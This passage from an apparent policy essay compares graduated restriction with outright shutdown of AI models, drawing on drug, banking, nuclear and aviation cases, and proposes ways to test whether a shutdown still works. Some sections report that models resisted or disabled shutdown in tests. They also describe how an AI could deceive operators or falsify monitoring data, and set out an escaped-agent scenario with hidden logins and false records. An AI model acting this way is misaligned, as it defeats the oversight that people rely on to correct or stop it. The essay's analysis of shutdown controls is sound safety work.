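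By March 2000 the FDA had received around 90 reports of liver failure, more than 60 of them fatal. Doctors do not report every case, so the true number was probably higher. Some of these patients had fallen ill before Britain acted, and a few might have done badly on other treatments, so the 28-month delay did not cause all of the deaths. Britain's choice was also easier because the drug was new there and few people relied on it, whereas hundreds of thousands of Americans were already taking it.

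An AI company relies on a similar measure when it keeps a model in service on condition that its business customers check the output. It would need to find out how many of them do so.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology start-ups, tripled in size between 2019 and 2021. About 94 per cent of its deposits exceeded the government insurance limit, so its customers had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. The bank had put much of that money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose.

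Federal Reserve supervisors saw several of the bank's weaknesses. In November 2021 they issued six formal criticisms of how it planned for a shortage of cash. In May 2022 they criticised its board and its risk management. In August they lowered its management rating, which limited its expansion, and started work on an agreement that would commit it to improvements, which was still unfinished seven months later.

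On 8 March 2023 the bank announced that it had lost $1.8 billion selling bonds and needed new capital. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day and were expected to withdraw another $100 billion on 10 March. Regulators closed the bank that morning. The bank had 31 open criticisms from supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks. The government's deposit insurer first estimated its own loss at $20 billion.

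Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, published a review the following month. He found that supervisors had not fully appreciated the bank's weaknesses as it grew, and had not done enough to make it fix the problems they identified. He said they had kept gathering evidence and seeking consensus when they should have escalated. Barr partly blamed a looser approach to supervision under his predecessor, Randal Quarles, who disputed this. Barr was reviewing his own institution and had long favoured stricter rules, but his criticism that supervisors acted too slowly is consistent with the dates.

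The bank's weakness built up slowly enough for ordinary escalation to work, if supervisors had moved faster. Opponents of graduated restriction could point out that the mild steps lasted 16 months and the run took only two days, but no supervisor could have fixed the bank in those two days, whatever powers they had. A flaw in an AI model's safeguards can likewise cause little harm for months until someone publishes a way to exploit it. A company that escalates only in proportion to the harm so far would then be too slow.

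### Industry pressure at Peach Bottom

American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. INPO inspects its members' plants and presses them to improve, but it cannot close one. In the 1980s, one of the hardest plants to improve was Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, as the political scientist Joseph Rees describes in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994).

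Gunningham and Sinclair, who draw on Rees, describe how INPO moves from education to peer pressure and then to increasingly threatening letters. After five frustrating years with an unresponsive company, it turned to the NRC, which could shut a plant down. On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered Peach Bottom to close after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. The plant stayed closed for two years, and the company's leaders lost their jobs.

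Supporters of graduated measures can argue that they worked, because INPO's pressure was enough for most plants and the NRC dealt with one that ignored it. Gunningham and Sinclair credit the "gorilla in the closet", a regulator everyone knew could close a plant. Their explanation fits the theory of the enforcement pyramid.

The five years are harder to defend. The plant had no serious accident in that time, but its safety depended partly on luck because operators were sleeping on duty. It is also unclear how much INPO's pressure contributed to the closure, since the NRC might have closed any plant where it found operators asleep.

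### Two cases where a partial measure was enough

On 5 January 2024 a panel covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737-9, a version of the MAX, shortly after take-off, but nobody died. The next day the FAA grounded the 171 planes with this kind of panel and left the other versions of the MAX flying. On 24 January the FAA announced that each plane could return once it had passed a detailed inspection, and that Boeing could not expand production of the MAX for now (FAA, 2024).

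Investigators found that the panel had left Boeing's factory without four of its bolts. The inspections covered planes already in service, and the production limit gave Boeing time to improve its work. In October 2025, after reviewing the factories, the FAA let Boeing increase output from 38 planes a month to 42.

This measure was narrow but decisive, because no suspect plane could fly until someone had checked it. It worked partly because the fault was easy to find: a mechanic can see whether a bolt is missing, and a plane that passes stays fixed. Nobody can inspect an AI model for a dangerous ability with that much confidence. Developers come closest when the danger lies in a separate feature they can turn off, such as a connection to a payment system.

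The other case is rosiglitazone, from the same class of drugs as troglitazone. In 2007 researchers linked it to heart attacks. In September 2010 European regulators suspended it, while the FDA limited it to patients who could not control their diabetes with other drugs. A re-examination of a large trial then found no clear increase in heart attacks, and the FDA began lifting its limits in 2013, but the drug never returned to the European market. *Thiazolidin-2,4-Dione Scaffold* gives the same years for the American restriction and its removal.

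Restricting rosiglitazone was enough because the danger was apparently small or absent. The case offers only limited support for the claim that a milder measure is easier to reverse after a false alarm, because American prescriptions had collapsed by 2013 and did not recover. The two drugs suggest that regulators should not respond to every suspect drug in the same way. Always withdrawing such drugs would have been right for troglitazone but probably wrong for rosiglitazone, while always restricting them would have been too lenient for troglitazone.

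### Prompt corrective action

In the 1980s American regulators let hundreds of insolvent savings banks stay open, hoping they would recover. Many took bigger risks instead, and the clean-up cost taxpayers about $124 billion. Congress responded in 1991 with prompt corrective action, which requires regulators to take particular steps when a bank's capital falls below fixed levels. Capital is the owners' stake, which absorbs losses before depositors or their insurer do.

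The table gives the main thresholds, using current figures. Banks must also meet several other ratios.

| Category | Capital | What the law requires |
|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | At least 10% of risk-weighted assets | Nothing |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% to 10% | Permission to take deposits through brokers |
| Undercapitalised | 6% to 8% | A plan to rebuild capital, no dividends, limits on growth |
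| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | At least one stronger measure, such as selling shares or replacing managers |
| Critically undercapitalised | Tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less | Closure or a government-appointed manager within 90 days, unless regulators justify an alternative |

This is an escalation ladder with fixed triggers. A bank that loses its capital suddenly can fall several categories at once, so regulators do not have to work through each step. They may also act before a bank reaches a threshold, and the law's main effect is to stop them from waiting once it has.

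Early evidence on prompt corrective action was encouraging. Raj Aggarwal and Kevin Jacques reported in 2001 that banks had raised their capital ratios after the system began, without taking on more credit risk to compensate. Both weak banks and those with adequate capital did this, which suggests that banks wanted to stay clear of the thresholds. But the American economy was strong in the 1990s and Congress had changed other banking rules at the same time, so prompt corrective action may explain only part of the improvement.

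Other researchers doubted that the new thresholds would trigger action early enough. In 1995, David Jones and Kathleen King applied them to the 1980s and found that most troubled banks would not have counted as undercapitalised. In 1997, Joe Peek and Eric Rosengren reached a similar conclusion about New England, where supervisors had usually identified problem banks, and often acted against them, before their capital fell below the thresholds.

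The financial crisis was a harder test of prompt corrective action, with 322 American banks failing between 2008 and 2010. Congress's auditors concluded in 2011 that it had not prevented widespread losses to the deposit insurance fund, because capital usually falls only after a bank's other problems are well advanced. Regulators had often noticed those problems much earlier but acted on them inconsistently. The auditors recommended adding earlier triggers. The figures cannot show how much worse the losses would have been if regulators had been free to wait, as they were in the 1980s.

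Silicon Valley Bank exposed the same weakness. Its reported capital kept it in the highest capital category until it failed. At the end of 2022, its losses on bonds it planned to hold to maturity were about $15 billion, nearly as much as its shareholders' equity, but accounting rules let it exclude those losses from its capital.

A trigger based on unresolved warnings would have forced supervisors to act sooner. If the law had required a binding order whenever a serious criticism remained open for six months, they would have had to issue one in May 2022, ten months before the run. However, similar banks had about ten open criticisms each, so the rule might also have produced orders against many banks in no danger. Regulators will find it difficult to choose a trigger that both responds early and rarely gives a false alarm.

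An AI regulator that wanted fixed triggers would have to make this choice without decades of comparable accounts. Counting confirmed injuries would be like relying on capital, because the count rises only after people have been hurt. Counting the days that a known way around a safeguard remains unfixed would give earlier warning, but would include many flaws that nobody ever exploits. Any early steps based on that count should therefore be light, and regulators could reserve mandatory shutdown for a measure that is harder to dispute. Companies, like banks, would have a reason to influence the measurement, so someone else should make it.

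### Hindsight and selection

People judge a decision more harshly when they know that it ended badly. In 1995 Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski gave two groups of volunteers the same information about a city's flood risk and asked them about a precaution the city could pay for. In the group that had to decide in advance, 24 per cent thought the precaution worthwhile. The other group was told that a flood had since happened, and 57 per cent of them thought the city negligent for not taking the precaution.

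Every investigator of the 737 MAX, Davis-Besse and Silicon Valley Bank already knew the outcome. NRC staff said they would have shut Davis-Besse down at once if they had known about the hole, according to Ideastream's *Regulating the NRC* (2002). They had based their decision on cracked nozzles, and none of them had told managers that the cracks were likely to be bad enough to break a nozzle off. Judged only on the risk from cracks, the compromise looks less reckless than it did once photographs of the hole appeared. But the NRC knew that French plants had reported corrosion from leaking coolant during the previous decade, so the staff had less excuse for not considering corrosion.

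Documents written before the outcome are the best protection against hindsight bias. The FAA's December 2018 estimate and the NRC staff's September 2001 conclusions show what officials believed when they still had a choice. The missing record of the NRC's final meeting is a serious loss for the same reason.

Good documentation of a case does not remove selection bias. NRC officials told GAO that they used the same process for about 1,500 licensing decisions a year. Few of those can have involved a possible shutdown, so 1,500 is too large a denominator for the one failure, but nobody has published the number that did. An NRC memorandum shows that staff had proposed a similar order for Unit 2 of the Donald C. Cook plant in Michigan and then dropped it. Congress did not commission a long report on that decision, and accounts of Davis-Besse rarely mention it.

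Needless shutdowns attract even less attention than successful restrictions. Suppose a regulator receives 200 warnings, 10 of which concern a grave danger. If it always restricts, up to 10 disasters may follow, and investigators will write about each one. If it always shuts down, there will be no disasters but 190 needless closures. Nobody is likely to investigate these closures, whose costs fall on scattered customers and businesses.

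The research on prompt corrective action suffers less from this problem, because every American bank reports its capital and researchers can include the ones that recovered. For other industries, researchers would have to start from the decisions, for example by collecting every case in which NRC staff drafted a shutdown order or FAA engineers recommended a grounding, and follow each one whether or not an accident came later. Until then, the case histories can show how a partial measure fails, for example when officials overrate it or never set an end date, but not how often this happens.

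## Whether an unused shutdown still works

The regulators in those cases were able to impose the severe measure once they chose to. The FAA could ground every American 737 MAX in a day, and regulators closed Silicon Valley Bank in a morning. Opponents of graduated restriction fear that, after years of relying on milder measures, AI companies and governments will be unable to shut down an AI system when they need to.

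A shutdown can become unusable if its equipment or procedures fail without anyone noticing. Officials may also discover that a legal power nobody has exercised does not cover the emergency, or customers may depend on a model so heavily that nobody is willing to order its withdrawal.

### Faults that nobody notices

On 25 February 1983, an automatic signal to shut down a reactor at the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey had no effect because two circuit breakers stuck. An operator shut the reactor down by hand about half a minute later. Investigators, who largely blamed poor maintenance, then found that the breakers had also failed three days earlier. Nobody had noticed that failure because an operator had used the manual control at almost the same moment.

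Engineers look for dormant faults with proof tests, deliberately operating a safety system to see whether it works. These tests are routine in refineries and chemical plants, and Feldgoise and colleagues compare AI kill switches to the safety systems that halt both when conditions become hazardous.

Suppose dormant faults arise at a constant rate r, and a test every T years finds and repairs all of them. The probability that the system has failed by t years after a test is 1 − exp(−rt). An emergency could come at any time between tests, so the chance that the system fails when someone needs it is the average over the whole interval:

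1 − (1 − exp(−rT)) / (rT)

If faults arise at a rate of r per year and the shutdown is tested every T years, the chance that it fails when needed is about rT/2 when rT is small, because a fault that arises between two tests goes unnoticed for half the interval on average. If r is 0.1, or one fault every ten years, the chance of failure is about 5 per cent with annual tests and about 0.4 per cent with monthly tests. With a test every five years, it is about 21 per cent (rT/2 gives 25). If nobody tests the system for ten years, it is more likely than not to be broken by the end.

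Software fits this formula only loosely because it does not wear out and usually stops working when someone changes something. A company might move a model to new servers and forget to add them to the shutdown script, or an engineer's permission to use the script might lapse. Testing after every major change would catch more of these faults than testing on a fixed schedule. A backup copy of the script offers limited protection because it contains the same mistakes as the original, just as both of Salem's breakers had the same fault.

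The formula fits organisations even less well. Staff leave, forget procedures and change their phone numbers. Drills reveal these faults, but they also train the people who take part, which lowers the fault rate. Working equipment is also useless if nobody operates it. Perez describes a man whose clothing caught in an escalator at a station near Boston in February 2026. Passengers walked past for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later.

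The formula also assumes that emergencies and faults are unrelated, which may be false for an AI system working against its operators. Fortune (2026) reported in April that some models have resisted or disabled shutdown in tests. Colgan and colleagues point out that a capable system could deceive the people who would order a shutdown, or feed them false monitoring data. Such a system might make several safeguards fail together, and a good record in ordinary tests would be weak evidence against that risk.

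### Powers that nobody has exercised

In an October 2026 paper for Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, Colgan and colleagues list six escalating responses to an escaped AI system: monitoring, revoking the system's logins, shutting down the model, shutting down the data centre, forcing network companies to disconnect it, and cutting its power. They thought US officials could not lawfully cut the power in time.

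Their main scenario shows how the earlier steps could fail. A mid-sized firm adapts a licensed model for commercial cyber operations and runs it on rented data-centre equipment. Over several weeks, the resulting agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities. It creates logins that nobody has listed and sends the firm false records. The model's original developer can't shut the agent down because the licence gave it no control over the firm's version.

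Even in this case, where the hardware is in an identifiable place, Colgan and colleagues describe five problems that could make an order to cut the power fail, including difficulty locating the agent, on-site backup power, and doubts about which laws and institutions apply. Backup power kept data centres running in two recent events, and data centres can also disconnect from the grid deliberately. During a heatwave in July 2026, the Energy Department told East Coast data centres to use their own generators so that households had more power for air conditioning (Hale, 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*).

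The legal problem may be harder to solve. Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) explains that grid rules do not provide for disconnecting an industrial facility urgently. If the companies refused, officials would probably need a court order, and the agent might copy itself elsewhere before they got one. Colgan and colleagues accept that cutting the power is unlikely to work against an agent that can move faster than officials can find it.

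This is strong evidence that the power to disconnect a data centre is unreliable, but not that disuse has weakened it. American law may never have provided a fast way to do this, and some of the equipment may never have existed, in which case there was nothing for disuse to weaken. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* identifies no technological obstacle to controls at the level of the data centre, such as switches that turn off chips, but reports that controls built into the chips themselves lack even working prototypes.

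A legal power can weaken through disuse even if it remains in the statute. In West Virginia v. EPA (2022), the Supreme Court was suspicious partly because the EPA claimed to have found an "unheralded power" in an old statute. A regulator that had never used a statute against an AI company could face the same suspicion the first time it ordered a shutdown. It could not ask a federal court for advice beforehand, because federal courts decide only actual disputes. Supporters of graduated restriction could argue that small orders produce the rulings a regulator needs. Those rulings would settle some questions, such as whether the statute covers hosted models, but a judge who had allowed a limit on one feature might still reject a full shutdown.

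It can also be unclear who inside a company has the authority to order a shutdown. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) could not establish which body at Google DeepMind can halt a deployment independently of executives. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. An engineer with a working shutdown script may therefore lose time during an incident finding out who can approve its use.

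The index also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if they approached a dangerous limit. The companies have become less willing to stop, but some of them tied the change to what their competitors do, and the finding is not evidence that partial measures caused it.

### Dependence that makes shutdown too costly

*The Closing Window*, published in August 2026, classes society's dependence on AI as difficult to reverse, a step below the release of a catastrophically dangerous model, which it classes as almost impossible to reverse. As the economy, the armed forces and households come to rely on AI, the immediate losses from restraint become easier to see. Investors commit money on the assumption that progress will continue, and people may grow attached to AI companions. A government that restricted AI could then face popular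 opposition even if the danger outweighed these losses.

The paper is about restraining the development of new models, and it suggests letting people keep using safe existing ones to reduce the burden. A government that withdraws a deployed model cannot let people keep using that model, although it can leave others available. The paper also warns that nobody can identify a point of no return in advance, so it recommends acting early. Its account of dependence is an argument about incentives, and it does not measure how much harder each year of use makes a shutdown.

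The June 2026 withdrawal of Fable 5 gave businesses some experience of losing a model. An account published by the security company Quick Heal called the loss more than an inconvenience for many companies. But the model had been public for only three days, so the episode is weak evidence of what would happen if businesses lost one they had used for years. By October, when several bills on controlling AI were before Congress, *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* (McEachran, 2026) was advising organisations to plan for a shutdown, but this does not show that many have done so. A count of the businesses that have switched off a model and carried on working would be much better evidence.

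Google engineers explained in a 2016 book that Chubby, an internal service, failed so rarely that other teams built systems that could not run without it. To limit this dependence, they briefly took Chubby down in any quarter when it had not failed enough, which exposed the teams that had no backup. An AI company could do the same with a model, after warning hospitals and other essential users.

In the decision model's first example, backups that reduced the cost of shutdown from 40 to 30 would lower the threshold for shutdown from 70 to 50 per cent.

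Dependence also makes shutdown tests more expensive, so a company may run fewer of them. Suppose a test costs k, emergencies occur at a rate d, and a failed shutdown costs L. Using the rT/2 approximation, the yearly cost of testing and of failed shutdowns together is

k/T + dLrT/2

which is lowest when T is the square root of 2k/(dLr). If a test costs 1, an emergency comes once in ten years, a failed shutdown costs 100 and r is 0.1, the company should test about every 1.4 years. If dependence makes each test four times as expensive, the best interval doubles to 2.8 years, and the chance of failure rises from about 7 to about 13 per cent. The company would be behaving sensibly by its own accounts, but its shutdown would still become less reliable. A higher L would justify more frequent tests, and a company that ignores harm to the public will set L too low.

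Partial measures could increase or reduce customers' dependence on a model. A restriction that keeps the model in service gives customers more time to build on it, but a customer who loses a feature for a week has a reason to arrange a backup. No study appears to have measured which effect is larger.

### Whether partial measures count as practice

Supporters of graduated restriction reasonably reply to the concern that the ability to shut down a system weakens without use. They argue that staff who regularly block accounts or redirect requests use some of the same logins, routing systems and chains of command that a shutdown would require. Opponents answer that these smaller measures replace shutdown practice. The table shows roughly which parts of a shutdown a typical restriction would exercise.

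| Part of a shutdown | Does a restriction exercise it? |
|---|---|
| Staff notice an alert and contact someone who can act | Yes |
| Logins and permissions work | Partly, if a shutdown uses the same ones |
| The company redirects or refuses requests | Usually |
| Staff find every running copy | No |
| Staff cancel tasks already in progress | Rarely |
| Senior executives or officials approve the order | Rarely, since junior staff can often approve a small limit |
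| Customers switch to a backup | Only for the restricted feature |

Refinery operators have a similar problem with emergency valves. Closing one completely would stop production, so they sometimes move it only partway to check that it is not stuck. This "partial-stroke test" finds some faults but cannot show that the valve will close tightly, so operators use it between full tests, not as a replacement for them.

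Using restrictions regularly can make a shutdown more reliable, but it can become much less reliable if they replace full drills. Suppose dormant faults arise in a company's shutdown system at a rate of 0.1 a year, and the restrictions it uses every month reveal 60 per cent of them. If the company also runs a full drill every five years, the restrictions reduce the average chance that a shutdown would fail from 21 per cent to about 10 per cent. But if a company that ran full drills every year stops because it considers the restrictions enough practice, the faults they don't reveal will accumulate, and the chance of failure will rise from about 5 per cent to about 33 per cent after ten years.

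How much practice a restriction provides also depends on how the company built it. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes Agent Kill Switch, a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company's account. An operator who halts sessions every week probably learns much about whether the broader halts would work. But a filter that blocks questions about viruses may share almost nothing with the procedure for shutting down servers.

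The few real cases do not settle the dispute. Anthropic had been redirecting blocked Fable 5 requests to another model since launch, and it withdrew Fable 5 within hours of the government's order. That fits the supporters' reply, but nobody has shown that the redirection made the withdrawal faster. OpenAI's experience in July 2026 counts against the reply. Its partial fix involved some of the same steps as a shutdown, but the full shutdown two weeks later was still slow and incomplete at first.

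OpenAI has since changed its procedure. When an automatic monitor raises an alert, staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, according to The Next Web (2026). The rule makes stopping the default, so nobody has to argue for it, and each pause gives staff some practice at stopping. Half an hour is short compared with the three-day attack on Hugging Face, but Knight Capital lost $440 million in under an hour. OpenAI eventually wants severe problems to trigger a shutdown without human approval.

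Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had also stopped some training for two weeks, the first time it had paused any AI development over safety. A pause in training gives managers practice in accepting a delay, but not in withdrawing a model from millions of customers.

### Shutdown drills

No company or government appears to have published the results of a drill in which it shut down a deployed AI model. RAND's crisis exercises tested how officials make decisions, but the players did not operate any shutdown equipment.

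The closest thing to a record of a drill is a survey answer from the Chinese developer Z.ai, which reported in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Internal Monitoring and Control Interventions* (2025) that it had run at least one full live emergency drill in the previous 12 months. Z.ai also reported having a written plan with a named incident commander, staff on duty at all hours, and the ability to return a model to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours. But these claims are self-reported, the survey includes no results from the drill, and returning to an earlier version is a partial measure.

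Anthropic has published test results for an earlier stage, detecting a problem. According to Axios, the company ran its automatic monitor ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. The monitor missed 20 of the attacks in all ten runs and caught only eight in all ten. Anthropic designed the attacks for the test, so the figures do not show how many real attacks the monitor would miss. Even so, a fast shutdown may be of little use if nobody knows it is needed.

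*Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command* (Tsipursky, 2026) proposes a drill that a broadband company could run on an AI agent before giving it real powers. An employee asks the agent to make several harmless simulated changes, including a delayed message to a supplier and a delayed update to a customer's account. Halfway through, the employee withdraws permission. Without treating a green light on a control panel as proof, someone else then checks whether the delayed actions stopped, whether the agent's logins still work, whether it had passed tasks to other agents, and whether the logs recorded all this.

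A drill for a widely used model should measure at least four things. The first is the time to stop, which depends heavily on when the clock starts. OpenAI took ten days from the start of its shutdown to the last missed version, but 32 days from the alert on 27 June. Members of Congress asked the company for most of the relevant dates in a letter (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026), including when the agent reached the internet, when OpenAI learned of the incident and when it had fully stopped the agent. A company that recorded these times in every drill could see whether detection, approval or technical work caused most of the delay.

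A shutdown test should also measure the share of copies stopped. Staff cannot calculate this from their own list of copies, because the dangerous ones may be missing from it. Testers could instead hide some harmless copies and see how many the staff find. If the staff found all 20 hidden copies, they could still be missing up to about 14 per cent of such copies, at 95 per cent confidence. If they found all 60 of 60, the figure would fall to about 5 per cent. Neither result would apply to an agent that was better at hiding copies than the testers.

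The harm caused by a shutdown is harder to measure safely, because a realistic drill could itself hurt someone. A company could begin by shutting off service in one region for an hour at night and asking essential users what failed. This test will underestimate the harm of a week-long shutdown, because many customers can wait an hour. The company could also study its accidental outages, which show what customers lose when a service stops without warning.

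The last measurement is how long it takes to restore service, including deciding whether the model is safe. A fast restart makes a false alarm less disruptive, but staff under pressure to restart quickly might skip the safety check. The drill should therefore sometimes include a fault that ought to keep the model offline.

O'Brien and colleagues recommended that developers set up dedicated teams to maintain their response procedures, and Tsipursky wants outside evaluators to confirm that an agent's access ends when the company says it does. Publishing all the details might help attackers by revealing which copies staff failed to find. A company could instead give the details to a regulator and publish only the four measurements, which would let customers and rivals see whether its shutdown was getting better or worse.
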